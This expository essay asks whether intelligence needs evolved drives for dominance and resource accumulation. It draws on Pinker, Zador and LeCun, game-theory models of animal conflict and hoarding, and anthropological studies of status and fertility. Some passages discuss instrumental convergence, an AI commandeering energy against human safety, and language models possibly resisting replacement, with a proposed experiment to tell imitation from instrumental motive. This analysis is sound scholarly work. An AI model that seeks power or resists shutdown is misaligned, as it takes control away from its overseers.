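# Evolved drives for dominance and resources, and whether intelligence needs them

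## What is claimed, and what "necessary" could mean

People compete for rank, and many gather more wealth than they could ever use. Evolutionary biologists and psychologists trace both habits partly to natural selection. If ancestors who won contests over food and mates left more descendants, the motives that made them compete would have spread. Because people are also highly intelligent, it is easy to suppose that intelligence and these motives belong together. Whether they do is a question for evolutionary theory, psychology and philosophy. Engineers who build intelligent machines would also like to know whether a wish to dominate comes with intelligence.

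The psychologist Steven Pinker, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence does not need drives for dominance and resources. They hold that humans inherited these drives from their ancestors and that the drives are not part of intelligence itself. Some critics reply that intelligence needs motives of its own. Others reply that a capable agent will seek power as a means to whatever it wants.

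### The claim in its authors' own form

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, starts from the computational theory of mind, which treats beliefs as a kind of information, thinking as a kind of computation, and motivation as a kind of feedback and control. In this theory, reasoning means working out what leads to what, and motivation means comparing the present state with a goal state and acting to reduce the difference, roughly as a thermostat does.

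Pinker then defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal". On this definition, the goal has to come from something other than intelligence, and he concludes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He traces the goals of human despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". An intelligent system with a different history need not have such circuits.

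The 2015 essay discusses only domination. *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*, adds the accumulation of resources. There he describes natural selection as "an inherently competitive process" and writes that in human brains reasoning "comes bundled" with goals "such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". The word "bundled" implies that reasoning could exist without these goals. Pinker's imaginary example is the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, who use considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. The shmoos show that the idea of a clever creature without selfish goals makes sense, but leave open whether evolution or an engineer could produce one. Pinker's 2019 *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats the argument almost word for word and concludes that no "law of complex systems"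 turns intelligent agents into megalomaniacs.

The argument has a conceptual part, based on a definition, and a historical part, based on evidence about primates. The historical part needs some care because knowing where a motive came from in one species does not show that nothing else could produce it elsewhere.

Zador and LeCun made their version of the case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which Scientific American published in September 2019. Zador was then a professor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook. Their premises run as follows:

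1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
2. In living things intelligence is an adaptation, like horns, sharp claws or flight. It helps its owner survive, but it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".
3. Living things pursue survival and reproduction because natural selection wired those goals into their nervous systems as instincts, even in the simplest organisms.
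4. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
5. In AI, therefore, intelligence and survival come apart, and people can direct the intelligence to whatever goals they set.

The comparison with horns carries a good deal of the weight. Horns help a ram win fights, but they do not make it want to fight. That is a fair point about where a motive comes from. It is less help in predicting what an animal will do with its equipment, because horns play no part in choosing a plan and intelligence does. (The article also compares elephants and orangutans, to suggest that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence.)

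Zador and LeCun grant that among our "often violent" primate ancestors, intelligence was "key to social dominance" and helped those who had it reproduce. They offer this to explain why people confuse intelligence with dominance. But it is also a claim about history, and it leaves open the possibility that contests over rank helped make primates intelligent.

LeCun has not changed his mind. At a conference in Gurugram in February 2026, according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, he said that humans desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would have this desire only if people hardwired it into them. This claim is stronger than the 2019 premises, which rule out only natural selection as a source of a survival instinct, because it rules out every source except deliberate design.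 LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already argued over this point in 2019.

### The distinctions behind the claim

A baker wants to bake good bread. She shares a kitchen with several others, and it has one good oven.

Her intelligence is her ability to find means to goals across many kinds of situation, whatever the goals are. She works out that dough needs longer to rise in a cold room, and when the mill closes she finds another supplier. She could apply the same ability to planning a wedding or a burglary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in nearly the same way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes it from richer notions of rationality, on which some desires would be irrational however skilfully a person pursued them. The choice of definition matters because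 someone for whom "intelligent" includes good judgement about what is worth wanting has no reason to accept Pinker's step from the definition to the claim that goals are separate from intelligence.

A drive is a built-in motive that makes an agent value something for its own sake, such as food, rank or safety. The word has a looser meaning in writing about AI, which comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He called a tendency a "basic drive" if advanced AI systems would show it unless someone explicitly counteracted it. Bostrom objects that the word suggests an inner tug of the kind people feel. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although most have good reason to do it. They do it for the sake of something else, such as staying in business.

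The baker's tax return is an instrumental goal, which she pursues only as a means to something else. Good bread is her final goal, which she values for itself. An observer may find it hard to tell the two kinds apart, but a rough test is whether she still wants something once it no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a machine gave her perfect loaves for free. If she lost interest in flour, she had wanted it only as a means. If she kept filling the storeroom, she has come to value the flour itself or something else it brings her.

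The storeroom is a small case of resource accumulation, which means gathering and keeping more than present needs require. As the test suggests, quite different motives can lead to the same full storeroom. Bostrom observes that people usually seek far more than their basic biological needs require, partly for comfort but largely for social reasons, since wealth brings status, mates, friends and influence. In such social cases, people seek wealth as a means to satisfy a social drive.

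Status is relative access to contested resources and deference within a group. In the bakers' kitchen, a high-status baker gets the good oven at dawn. She might get it through dominance, which is priority over others gained by force or threat, because the others fear her temper or know she could cut off their flour. Or she might get it through prestige, which is deference that others give freely to someone with skill, knowledge or generosity. In that case, they offer her the oven because they admire her bread and hope to learn from watching her.

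The anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explained this second route to the top by social learning, in which people who flatter and stay close to a skilled person get better chances to copy them. Dominance is common across social species. According to the summary in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Henrich and Gil-White argued that only humans have prestige, because no other species relies so heavily on learning from others. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, reviews growing evidence that dominance matters in human groups and is separate from prestige. Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, describe a study that also found the distinction among the Mayangna, a small-scale society in Nicaragua. Participants saw people in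 different postures and judged whether each was likely to lead through accomplishment and shared knowledge or through aggression and intimidation. They matched the expression of pride to the accomplished leader, and a lowered head with a neutral face and an expansive posture to the intimidating one.

When LeCun derives a desire for domination from a craving for prestige, he conflates two things that these researchers distinguish. A person may love admiration without wanting to frighten anyone.

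The last distinction is between proximate and ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation of why the baker enjoys having the others defer to her describes how hormones, brain circuits and the way she grew up produce that enjoyment. An ultimate explanation describes why selection favoured the trait, for instance because ancestors who sought rank had greater reproductive success (the number of surviving offspring, or a proxy such as fertility or number of mates). The biologist Ernst Mayr made this distinction, and the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided each kind of explanation in two, as Nesse (2018) sets out in *Tinbergen's four questions*. Proximate explanations cover mechanism and individual development, while ultimate explanations cover evolutionary history and adaptive value. These explanations complement one another, and *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) follows Tinbergen on this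 point. Many disputes end once the parties notice that they are answering different questions about the same trait.

The word "ultimate" can mislead because it sounds like "final". Mayr himself later preferred "evolutionary", and Laland and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, want to drop the term but keep the distinction. An example of Mayr's, which appears in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, shows how an evolutionary cause can be mistaken for a goal. A warbler leaves New Hampshire for the south on a night in late August because ancestors with the same heritable habit reproduced successfully, but the bird need not have reproduction as a goal, or any goal at all. Likewise, rank helped the baker's ancestors reproduce, but she may want to rank above the others as a final goal, with no thought of children.

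### Three readings of "necessary"

Could someone be as resourceful as this baker without a drive for rank or a full storeroom? The answer depends on what "necessary" means.

On a constitutive reading, the drive is part of what intelligence is, so nothing could be intelligent without it. If that is false, the drive is contingent, meaning that it accompanies intelligence in some lineages and might be missing from others. A baker who solves every problem in the kitchen but does not care who ranks above whom would be a counterexample, and one sound counterexample is enough to refute the constitutive reading. The useful evidence is therefore evidence of intelligence without the drive, such as clever animals that do not fight for rank, clever people who do not seek it, or brain injuries that damage wanting and spare reasoning. A correlation between intelligence and dominance would not establish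 the constitutive reading, since two things can occur together without either being part of the other.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun argue most directly against this reading, and their definitions largely rule it out before any evidence is considered. A defender therefore has to challenge the definitions, for example by arguing that nothing could find means to goals without already having motives of its own. That would show that an intelligent agent needs some drive, but it would take another argument to show that it needs a drive for rank or wealth. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis takes the opposite position, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It concerns which agents are possible and does not settle which are likely.

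A brilliant baker who was indifferent to dominance and resources would refute the constitutive reading, but two other kinds of necessity would remain possible. On a developmental reading, intelligence needs the drives in order to evolve, or individuals need them in order to learn. The baker may have become brilliant only because she once had rivals to beat. Evidence about evolution would come from comparing lineages to see whether those with fiercer or more complicated contests over rank developed larger brains or better problem-solving, after accounting for diet and other influences. Evidence about learning would come from testing whether learners who grow up or train without competition fall short.

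Even a clear answer about primates would identify only one route to intelligence. A single intelligent system with a different history would show that there are others, without contradicting the account of primates. Zador and LeCun's premise that AI never went through natural selection is relevant here because it would give AI a different history. How intelligence arose also does not determine what it needs afterwards. Envy may have driven a baker to work for ten years, but the skill can remain after the envy fades.

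The remaining possibility is instrumental. A baker who cares only about bread still has reason to keep flour in reserve, save money and secure first claim on the oven in case someone else takes it, even if she gets no pleasure from rank. Instrumental convergence is the general idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* quotes a note in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio describes staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it as "stepping stones toward almost any other goal".

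This is the weakest sense of "necessary". Bostrom describes means that would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue. This allows exceptions. A baker who wants one loaf, and has the flour for it, gains little from a second sack. If the other bakers would throw out anyone who hogged the oven, hogging it is a bad plan. The relevant evidence would be mathematical results on how many goals more power would serve, and under what conditions, as well as observations of agents whose goals have nothing to do with power. The evolutionary history of human drives has little bearing on the claim, because the reasoning would be the same for an agent with no ancestors.

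Separating intelligence from motivation does not answer the instrumental reading, and Pinker responds to that worry with other arguments. In 2015 he considered a system so good at one of its goals, "like commandeering energy", that it would override human safety. He replied that AI progress was slow and predicted that engineers would have time to build in safeguards. In the Popular Science extract he added that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence". That reply helps if human safety is already one of the system's goals.

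Observing language models raises a particular difficulty, because these AI systems train on vast amounts of human writing. In the passage that Talking Points Memo quotes, Bengio suggests that imitation may reinforce self-preservation, because survival and control are pervasive themes in that writing. A model that resists replacement might therefore be reproducing a human motive, or it might be resisting because staying in operation serves its task. To tell these apart, an experimenter can use the test of the free loaves, changing the task so that staying in operation no longer helps and checking whether the resistance stops.

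## When natural selection favours competing for rank and storing resources

Pinker describes natural selection as an inherently competitive process. In one sense it always is, because heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring spread while others become rarer. But natural selection does not always favour animals that compete directly with each other. A well-camouflaged moth, for example, can leave more descendants than its neighbours without fighting them. Biologists have therefore asked when fighting, seeking rank or storing food helps an animal leave more descendants, and they have worked out much of the answer with simple mathematical models.

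### Why some animals fight and others give way

Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, found this puzzling, because the winner gains mates or territory, and one might expect selection to favour fighting to the death. They looked for a benefit to the restrained individual, because they doubted that selection often works for the good of a species, which was the usual explanation for restraint. They introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can outperform once most of a population adopts it.

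*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives the payoffs for the simplest example, the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals compete for a resource. A Hawk escalates until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Suppose gaining the resource adds 4 to an animal's reproductive success and an injury subtracts 10.

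- A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the resource and gains 4. The Dove gets 0.
- Two Doves settle the matter by display. Each wins half the time, so each averages 2.
- Two Hawks fight. Each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3.

A Hawk's average payoff depends on how common Hawks are. If Hawks make up a share *p* of the population, a Hawk averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and a Dove averages 2(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.2, Hawks average 2.6 and Doves 1.6, so Hawks become more common. When *p* is 0.6, Hawks average −0.2 and Doves 0.8, so Hawks become rarer. When *p* is 0.4, both average 1.2. A share of 0.4 could mean that 40% of the animals always fight, or that every animal fights 40% of the time.

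In general, the stable share of animals that fight is the value of the resource divided by the cost of injury. If the value exceeds the cost, every animal should fight. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* works through the case of a resource worth 2, and the other rows below use the same formula.

| Value of resource | Cost of injury | Stable share of Hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
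| 4 | 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 12 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |

Doubling the prize's value from 4 to 8 leaves the animals worse off, because they lose more from the extra fighting than they gain from the larger prize. They would all do better as Doves, but a single Hawk among Doves would get twice as much as each Dove. Selection can therefore favour an aggressive motive that doesn't benefit the animals on average.

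The formula depends on what counts as a cost. Krivan and Cressman (2022) measured it as time lost to fighting and recovery and found outcomes that the standard game never produces. The best strategy also depends on what an animal loses by retreating. In a computer simulation, Maynard Smith and Price gave contestants 60 points for winning, −100 for a serious injury and 0 for retreating unhurt. All-out fighters did badly against each other, averaging −19.5. The stable strategy was to fight by convention and use dangerous tactics only in reply to a dangerous attack. But if retreating also scored −100, as it would for an animal whose reproduction depends entirely on one battle, all-out fighting would be the best strategy.

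Later evidence suggests that an animal's future prospects matter more than retaliation. In *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of work, Leimar and McNamara (2023) report that other researchers quickly questioned the numbers behind the retaliation result, and conclude that dangerous fighting evolves where the loser has little chance of reproducing later. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps fight dangerously inside the fig where they emerge, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge in the fig.

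### From fights to a hierarchy

Real opponents usually differ in strength, unlike Hawks and Doves. Suppose the larger of two animals wins 70% of fights, and that the resource again adds 4 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. A smaller animal that fights can expect 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.8, while one that retreats gets 0. So it should retreat, and the larger animal takes the resource without a fight. If each animal is the larger one half the time, the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 2. The smaller animal should fight only when injury does little harm. If an injury subtracted only 1, it could expect 0.5 from fighting.

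This works only if the animals can tell who is stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a contest in rounds, like a butting match between rams, in which each round harms the loser twice as much as the one before. If the stronger animal wins every round, the loser should leave after the first. If it wins 70% of rounds, the stable strategy is to leave after losing the third. When the two are exactly matched, 28% of animals leave after one lost round and 72% carry on for four. The model thus predicts long fights mainly between near equals.

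Animals that meet repeatedly can also learn from earlier contests. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2013) models animals that use their past results to estimate their strength relative to an opponent. Once both animals expect the same one to win, the other gives way and they have a dominance relationship. A set of these relationships can form a hierarchy.

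Memory also makes rank valuable in itself. Suppose each contest is over a resource worth 4, and winning the first fight leads the opponent to give way in the next ten contests. The first fight is then worth up to 44, which far outweighs the harm of an injury, even though the food alone would not justify fighting. This fits Leimar and McNamara's observation that animals may fight while a hierarchy forms and then settle later conflicts without fighting. It also suggests why selection might favour a motive to win rank in addition to hunger.

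Rank need not depend on strength, however. A win or loss can change an animal's chances against opponents it has never met, which biologists call winner and loser effects. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes earlier work by van Doorn and colleagues in which these effects alone produced dominance among animals of identical ability. Selection can also favour staying out of the contest. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* explores the hypothesis that a loser effect helps low-ranked animals limit the costs of fighting. Selection should favour opting out when these animals can still reproduce a little without competing and most of the contested reproduction goes to those at the top. It could then favour ambition in some members of a hierarchy and deference in others.

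### When a resource is worth guarding

The value of winning depends on whether the winner can keep what it has won. Brown argued in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964) that birds evolve to defend a resource when it is both in short supply and economically defendable, meaning that the benefits of exclusive use outweigh the time, energy, risk and lost opportunities that defence involves.

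Suppose a bird gets 10 units of food from a patch it has to itself and 6 from a patch it shares. If the food is concentrated in one bush, driving off intruders might use up 3 units' worth of energy, leaving 7, so the bird does better to guard the patch. If the same food is scattered over a hillside, guarding might use up 5, leaving 5, so the bird does better to share. If food is so plentiful that sharing brings in 9, the bird does better to share even at the bush. Predictability matters because the energy used to guard a patch is wasted if the food moves elsewhere.

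Brown applied this reasoning to Brandt's cormorant, which nests on Pacific islands and cliffs. It feeds at sea, where no bird could guard the fish, so no amount of competition for food can lead it to defend a feeding territory. Good nesting space is limited and easy to defend, and the cormorant defends a few feet around its nest. Brown also noted that selection can sometimes maintain aggressiveness even where there is enough food for everyone, because if aggressive birds take all the suitable territory, the others cannot breed.

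Human foragers fit the theory less well. Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, compared published accounts of four Bushman groups in southern Africa and found that the most territorial lived where resources were sparsest and most variable, the reverse of what the simple model predicts. Parker, Parker and Codding (2019), in *When to defend?*, also find that defendability does not explain every case, and they add the profitability of a resource to the model. *An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* uses a large ethnographic database and finds that investment in owning territory increases with population density, fishing and warfare. Economic defendability predicts these associations, but so does a rival model in which foragers and their food resources coevolve.

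### Why rank can pay males more

Sexual selection is selection through competition for mates. In many species the female produces the eggs or carries the young and does most of the rearing, so time and food limit how many offspring she can have. A male that does little rearing can have more offspring by mating with more females. Winning a contest over mates is therefore worth more to him than to her, and the Hawk-Dove formula predicts more fighting when there is more to win.

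Brown's example is the sage grouse. Females nest alone, the chicks find their own food, and a male nearby would only make the nest easier for predators to see. The males gather on a display ground and fight for position. Dominant males obtained 74% of 174 observed matings. In a hypothetical group of ten males and ten females, with five chicks per female, a male with seven of the ten matings would father 35 chicks, while the other nine males would share 15. A dominant female might raise six chicks instead of five.

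The difference between the sexes depends on this arrangement, because a male gains less by winning fights where he has one mate and both parents must feed the young. Females fight just as fiercely when only one of them can breed, as honeybee queens do. The testosterone-sensitive circuits Pinker mentions are therefore the way one group of animals came to compete. The underlying condition for such competition is that a few winners can take most of the opportunities to reproduce. How far this holds for people depends on whether high-ranking men and women have more children, which can be measured.

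### When storing pays

An animal that stores food gives up a meal now for the chance of one later. Storing is better than eating at once if the chance of recovering the food, multiplied by its later value, exceeds its present value. Suppose a nut is worth 1 in autumn, when food is plentiful, and 4 in winter. The animal should then store the nut if its chance of recovering it is above 0.25. At a chance of 0.4, storing is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If theft cuts the chance to 0.2, storing is worth 0.8, and the animal should eat the nut at once.

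Theft also raises a problem of freeloading, which Andersson and Krebs analysed in 1978 with a game-theoretical model. They showed that hoarding can evolve through its benefit to individuals only if the hoarder is more likely than its rivals to recover the food. Suppose eight birds share a wood, a nut is worth 1 if eaten now and 4 if stored and eaten later, and there is a 0.8 chance that one of the birds finds a stored nut. If all are equally likely to find it, each has a chance of 0.1 and can expect 0.4 from it, but the storer has given up 1. If the storer instead has a chance of 0.4 and the others share the remaining 0.4 equally, the storer gains 0.6 overall and each rival gains about 0.23. To do better than a rival, the storer's chance must be higher by more than 0.25, to make up for the meal it gave up.

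A good memory for hiding places would give the storer this advantage, but may not be essential at the start. In *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding* (Smulders, 1998), hoarding can begin to spread in a group-living species without memory or any other special means of retrieval. A bird might have an advantage simply because it searches the kinds of branches where it hides food.

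Animals can also keep a store by guarding it. *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers* contrasts rodents that keep one well-defended larder with those that scatter many small, unguarded caches and lose more of them to thieves. Rank also matters because a dominant animal can rob others. Models of winter flocks predict that subordinate birds will store more than dominant ones, and that the gap will narrow when the birds can expect a hard winter.

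These models explain storing enough food for winter better than they explain accumulating more wealth than anyone could spend. If the first stored nut is worth 4 in winter because it prevents starvation, the two-hundredth may be worth less than the 1 it is worth now, in which case storing it is not worthwhile even if the store is perfectly safe. Competition for rank has no such limit, because rank depends on having more than one's rivals. This is consistent with Bostrom's observation that people seek wealth beyond their needs largely for social reasons.

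### Why a drive and not a calculation

The models show which behaviour selection favours, but not what motivates the animal. Animals seem to have evolved separate motives for things such as food, rank and safety, although in principle an animal could have a single final goal, leaving descendants, and calculate in each case whether fighting or storing would serve it.

Animals have evolved urges to store food and compete for rank partly because calculating when to do so is too hard. A squirrel in its first autumn has never seen a winter, so it cannot know from experience that buried nuts will be worth more later. An urge to bury them works without that knowledge. Deciding when to fight is harder still, because the result depends on what others will do. Leimar and McNamara distinguish "small worlds", where an animal could plausibly weigh all the probabilities, from "large worlds", where it has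 to rely on simpler rules that work reasonably well. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that it is easier for genes to produce a snake that never uses its fangs in certain contests than one that uses them only up to some exact intensity.

A drive can also guide learning. Leimar and McNamara recommend models in which animals learn roughly as in reinforcement learning, by repeating what has brought them rewards. Selection then shapes what an animal finds rewarding, and the animal learns from experience how to get it. An animal that finds winning rewarding can learn which rivals to challenge without knowing anything about its reproductive prospects.

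An animal may sometimes even do better by not calculating. Maynard Smith and Price point out that animals do well to avoid a reckless opponent, so an animal benefits from looking reckless, but others then benefit from challenging those that are only pretending. An animal might therefore gain from a rage that it cannot fake. They suggest that musth in male elephants may be an example. During musth, a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face and others avoid him, and he may keep some of the rank he gains even after musth ends.

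These arguments support built-in motives, but they do not show that the animal must consciously feel them. Leimar and McNamara discuss learning and simple rules without discussing feelings, and a rule could in principle work without any. Drives also have a drawback, since they can persist where they no longer help the animal. For example, a squirrel with a full bird feeder nearby all winter may still bury nuts. The main argument rests on how little animals can foresee, so it gives less reason to expect the same drives in an agent that could predict the consequences of its actions well.

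### How little intelligence the models assume

The contestants in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation follow fixed rules and have no memory of earlier contests. Real animals can come close to a stable strategy with rules almost as simple, without needing to understand the contest. Male dung flies, for example, wait at cow pats for females and then leave for fresher pats. Maynard Smith and Parker report that the departures fit the pattern expected if each male had a constant chance of leaving at any moment, and that males who left early and late had about equal mating success.

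Competition for rank can favour the ability to remember contests and infer who would win the next one. In *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, Doi and Nakamaru (2023) simulated groups of 10 to 50 animals in a Hawk-Dove game, where the resource was worth 4 points and losing a fight took away 30. Some strategies remembered up to 14 contests and could infer that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. These strategies usually came to dominate the population because they established a hierarchy sooner and so avoided damaging fights. Animals that relied only on their own contests did better in groups of 30 or more than in smaller ones. Doi and Nakamaru note that wasps can make this kind of inference.

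Whether selection favours competing for rank and storing resources therefore depends on ecology and competition: how much a winner gains, how much harm an injury does, whether one animal can keep others away, and how often thieves find a store. Under different conditions, selection can favour giving way or eating everything at once. This supports Pinker's claim that the drives have a source other than intelligence, and the same reasoning would apply to any system that spread through competitive selection, including an AI system. But competition for rank may still have helped some animals become intelligent, since a rival that remembers, predicts and deceives is harder to beat.

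## Field studies of status, wealth and reproduction

If natural selection gave people a drive for rank, those who gained rank should on average have left more descendants. Anthropologists can't count the children of Ice Age hunters, so they count those of living or recent people, mostly in societies without contraception or modern medicine. They have collected far more evidence about men than about women.

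### Status and men's reproductive success

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 288 statistical associations between men's status and their reproduction, drawn from 46 studies. The status measures cover physical formidability (such as height, strength or a record as a warrior), hunting skill, material wealth and political influence. The reproductive measures cover surviving children, births, child deaths, success in finding mates, and the "quality" of a man's wife, measured by things like her age and how much food she produces.

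Higher status went with greater reproductive success, with an overall effect of 0.19 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31). Von Rueden and Jaeggi also analysed 53 results on male nonhuman primates, in which the effect of dominance rank on mating success was 0.80 (interval 0.43 to 1.19).

These numbers are Fisher z values, although they appear as correlations in the paper's abstract. A correlation *r* must lie between −1 and 1, and estimates bunch up near those limits, which makes them awkward to average. Researchers therefore convert each correlation with the formula *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)] and average the converted values. The conversion hardly changes small correlations, so 0.19 is still about 0.19 after converting back, but 0.80 becomes about 0.66. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is about 44% for the primates and less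 than 4% for the men.

The primate figure also covers only mating, while the human figure combines mating with births, child survival and wife quality. Von Rueden and Jaeggi give separate human estimates for each outcome and distinguish monogamous societies from polygynous ones, where some men have several wives at once. In the table, a positive number means higher status went with greater success.

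| Outcome | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Fewer child deaths | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife quality | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The human effect is at most 0.20 even for mating success alone, so the mixture of outcomes does not explain the gap. How researchers measured status may explain some of it. Primatologists record which animal gives way to which, whereas many human studies recorded height or livestock, which only tend to bring status. Suppose men's real standing correlates at 0.4 with their number of children, and their height correlates at 0.5 with their standing. If height affects reproduction only through standing, height will correlate at only 0.2 with number of children.

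In his commentary *Status effects on men's reproductive success* (2016), the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith called the study important evidence on the evolutionary significance of gaining status, but described its comparison with other primates as brief. Status may still increase reproductive success less in men than in other male primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest possible reasons: people depend on one another for food, they can join forces against a bully, and women may have more choice of mates than other female primates do.

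Status also correlates much more strongly with births and mating than with child survival. Von Rueden and Jaeggi infer that traits that help men gain status evolved more for winning mates than for caring for children. But they caution that many children die of causes no father could prevent, which would weaken the correlation with child survival even if high-status men were devoted parents.

### Whether equality among foragers weakened selection for status

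Humans lived by foraging for most of their history, and many of the foragers anthropologists have studied are strikingly egalitarian. In mobile bands, adults (or at least the men) tend to make decisions by consensus, and leaders gain little from leading. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli report in *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* that there is almost no sustained evidence of institutionalised inequality before about 12,000 years ago, although anatomically modern humans had existed for at least 200,000 years by then. Status may therefore have made little difference to reproduction until people took up farming and herding. Von Rueden and Jaeggi call this the egalitarianism hypothesis and tested it by comparing societies that get their food in different ways.

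| Way of life | Effect of status | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 | 64 |
| Horticulture (garden plots, simple tools) | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 | 108 |
| Agriculture (ploughs, draught animals) | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 | 101 |
| Pastoralism (herding) | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 15 |

The hypothesis predicts a clearly smaller effect among foragers, but there is no sign of one. Pastoralists have the largest estimate, but it rests on only 15 results and its interval overlaps all the others. Some forager men evidently had more children than others despite political equality, and status helped to predict which men did.

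Selection for status may still have been stronger in some societies than in others. The intervals are wide enough that the correlations could really differ. The strength of selection also depends on how much reproductive success varies, as well as on the correlation. Suppose the standard deviation in men's number of children is half the average among foragers and equal to the average among farmers, where a few men have many wives. With a correlation of 0.18 in both places, a man whose status is one standard deviation above average would have 9% more children than average among the foragers and 18% more among the farmers.

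Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that among foragers, the number of children can vary only a little more among men than among women. They also cite studies of the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, that suggest reproductive inequality among men increased greatly as agriculture spread. They suggest that men at the very top may have gained far more than their analysis would detect, because it tests for a straight-line relationship. The field data are therefore good evidence that status helped men reproduce among foragers, but weaker evidence that it helped them as much as it did among farmers.

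Grouping societies by way of life also hides differences between them. Warriors had more surviving children than other men among the Yanomamö of South America but not among the Waorani, although both peoples are horticulturalists with similar politics. In the nineteenth century, landowners in rural Sweden had more surviving children, while wealth made little difference in a Finnish sample. Von Rueden and Jaeggi want future studies to measure what makes inequality possible in each place, such as whether people can move away and whether they can inherit valuable property.

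### Dominance and prestige among the Tsimane

Most of the studies in this compilation could not show whether a successful man was feared or admired. The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia have given anthropologists a better chance to find out. They grow plantains, rice and manioc, and also hunt, fish and gather. In *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues (2017) put the Tsimane population at about 16,000, in more than 90 villages. Its size allows some kinds of research that would be hard with most remaining foragers, whose populations are very small.

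*Status determinants, social incongruity and economic transition* describes early work there in which men judged 57 others on how much respect and influence they had, whether they got their way in a group, and whether they would win a one-on-one fight. *Why Do Men Seek Status?* (von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan, 2011) then measured dominance by the likelihood of winning a fight and prestige by community-wide influence. Von Rueden said he wanted to know whether "the aggressive bully or the charming Statesman" had more surviving children (Estrada, 2010, *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*).

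Dominant men and prestigious men both had more surviving children within marriage than other men of their age, and both had more affairs. Both also received support from allies and deference from rivals, but other villagers did not give them more food than anyone else. Unlike dominant men, prestigious men also lost fewer children and tended to marry women who had started having children early. Their wives' early start seemed to be the strongest link between status and reproduction.

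These results matter for LeCun's claim that people want to dominate because they crave prestige. If force and admiration each bring reproductive benefits by partly different routes, selection could have favoured a motive for each, and neither motive need come from the other. But the measures are imperfect, since a man may have influence partly because others fear him, and a strong man may be useful as an ally or a hunter.

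The wider evidence on dominance is consistent with this but limited. Zeng and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data using formidability as a stand-in for dominance and hunting ability as a stand-in for prestige. The effect on surviving children was 0.18 for formidability and 0.30 for hunting ability. The intervals were wide and few studies had measured both, so the difference does not prove that prestige has the larger effect. Among the Chabu of Ethiopia, who were foragers until recently, men whom others feared had more wives but not necessarily more surviving children.

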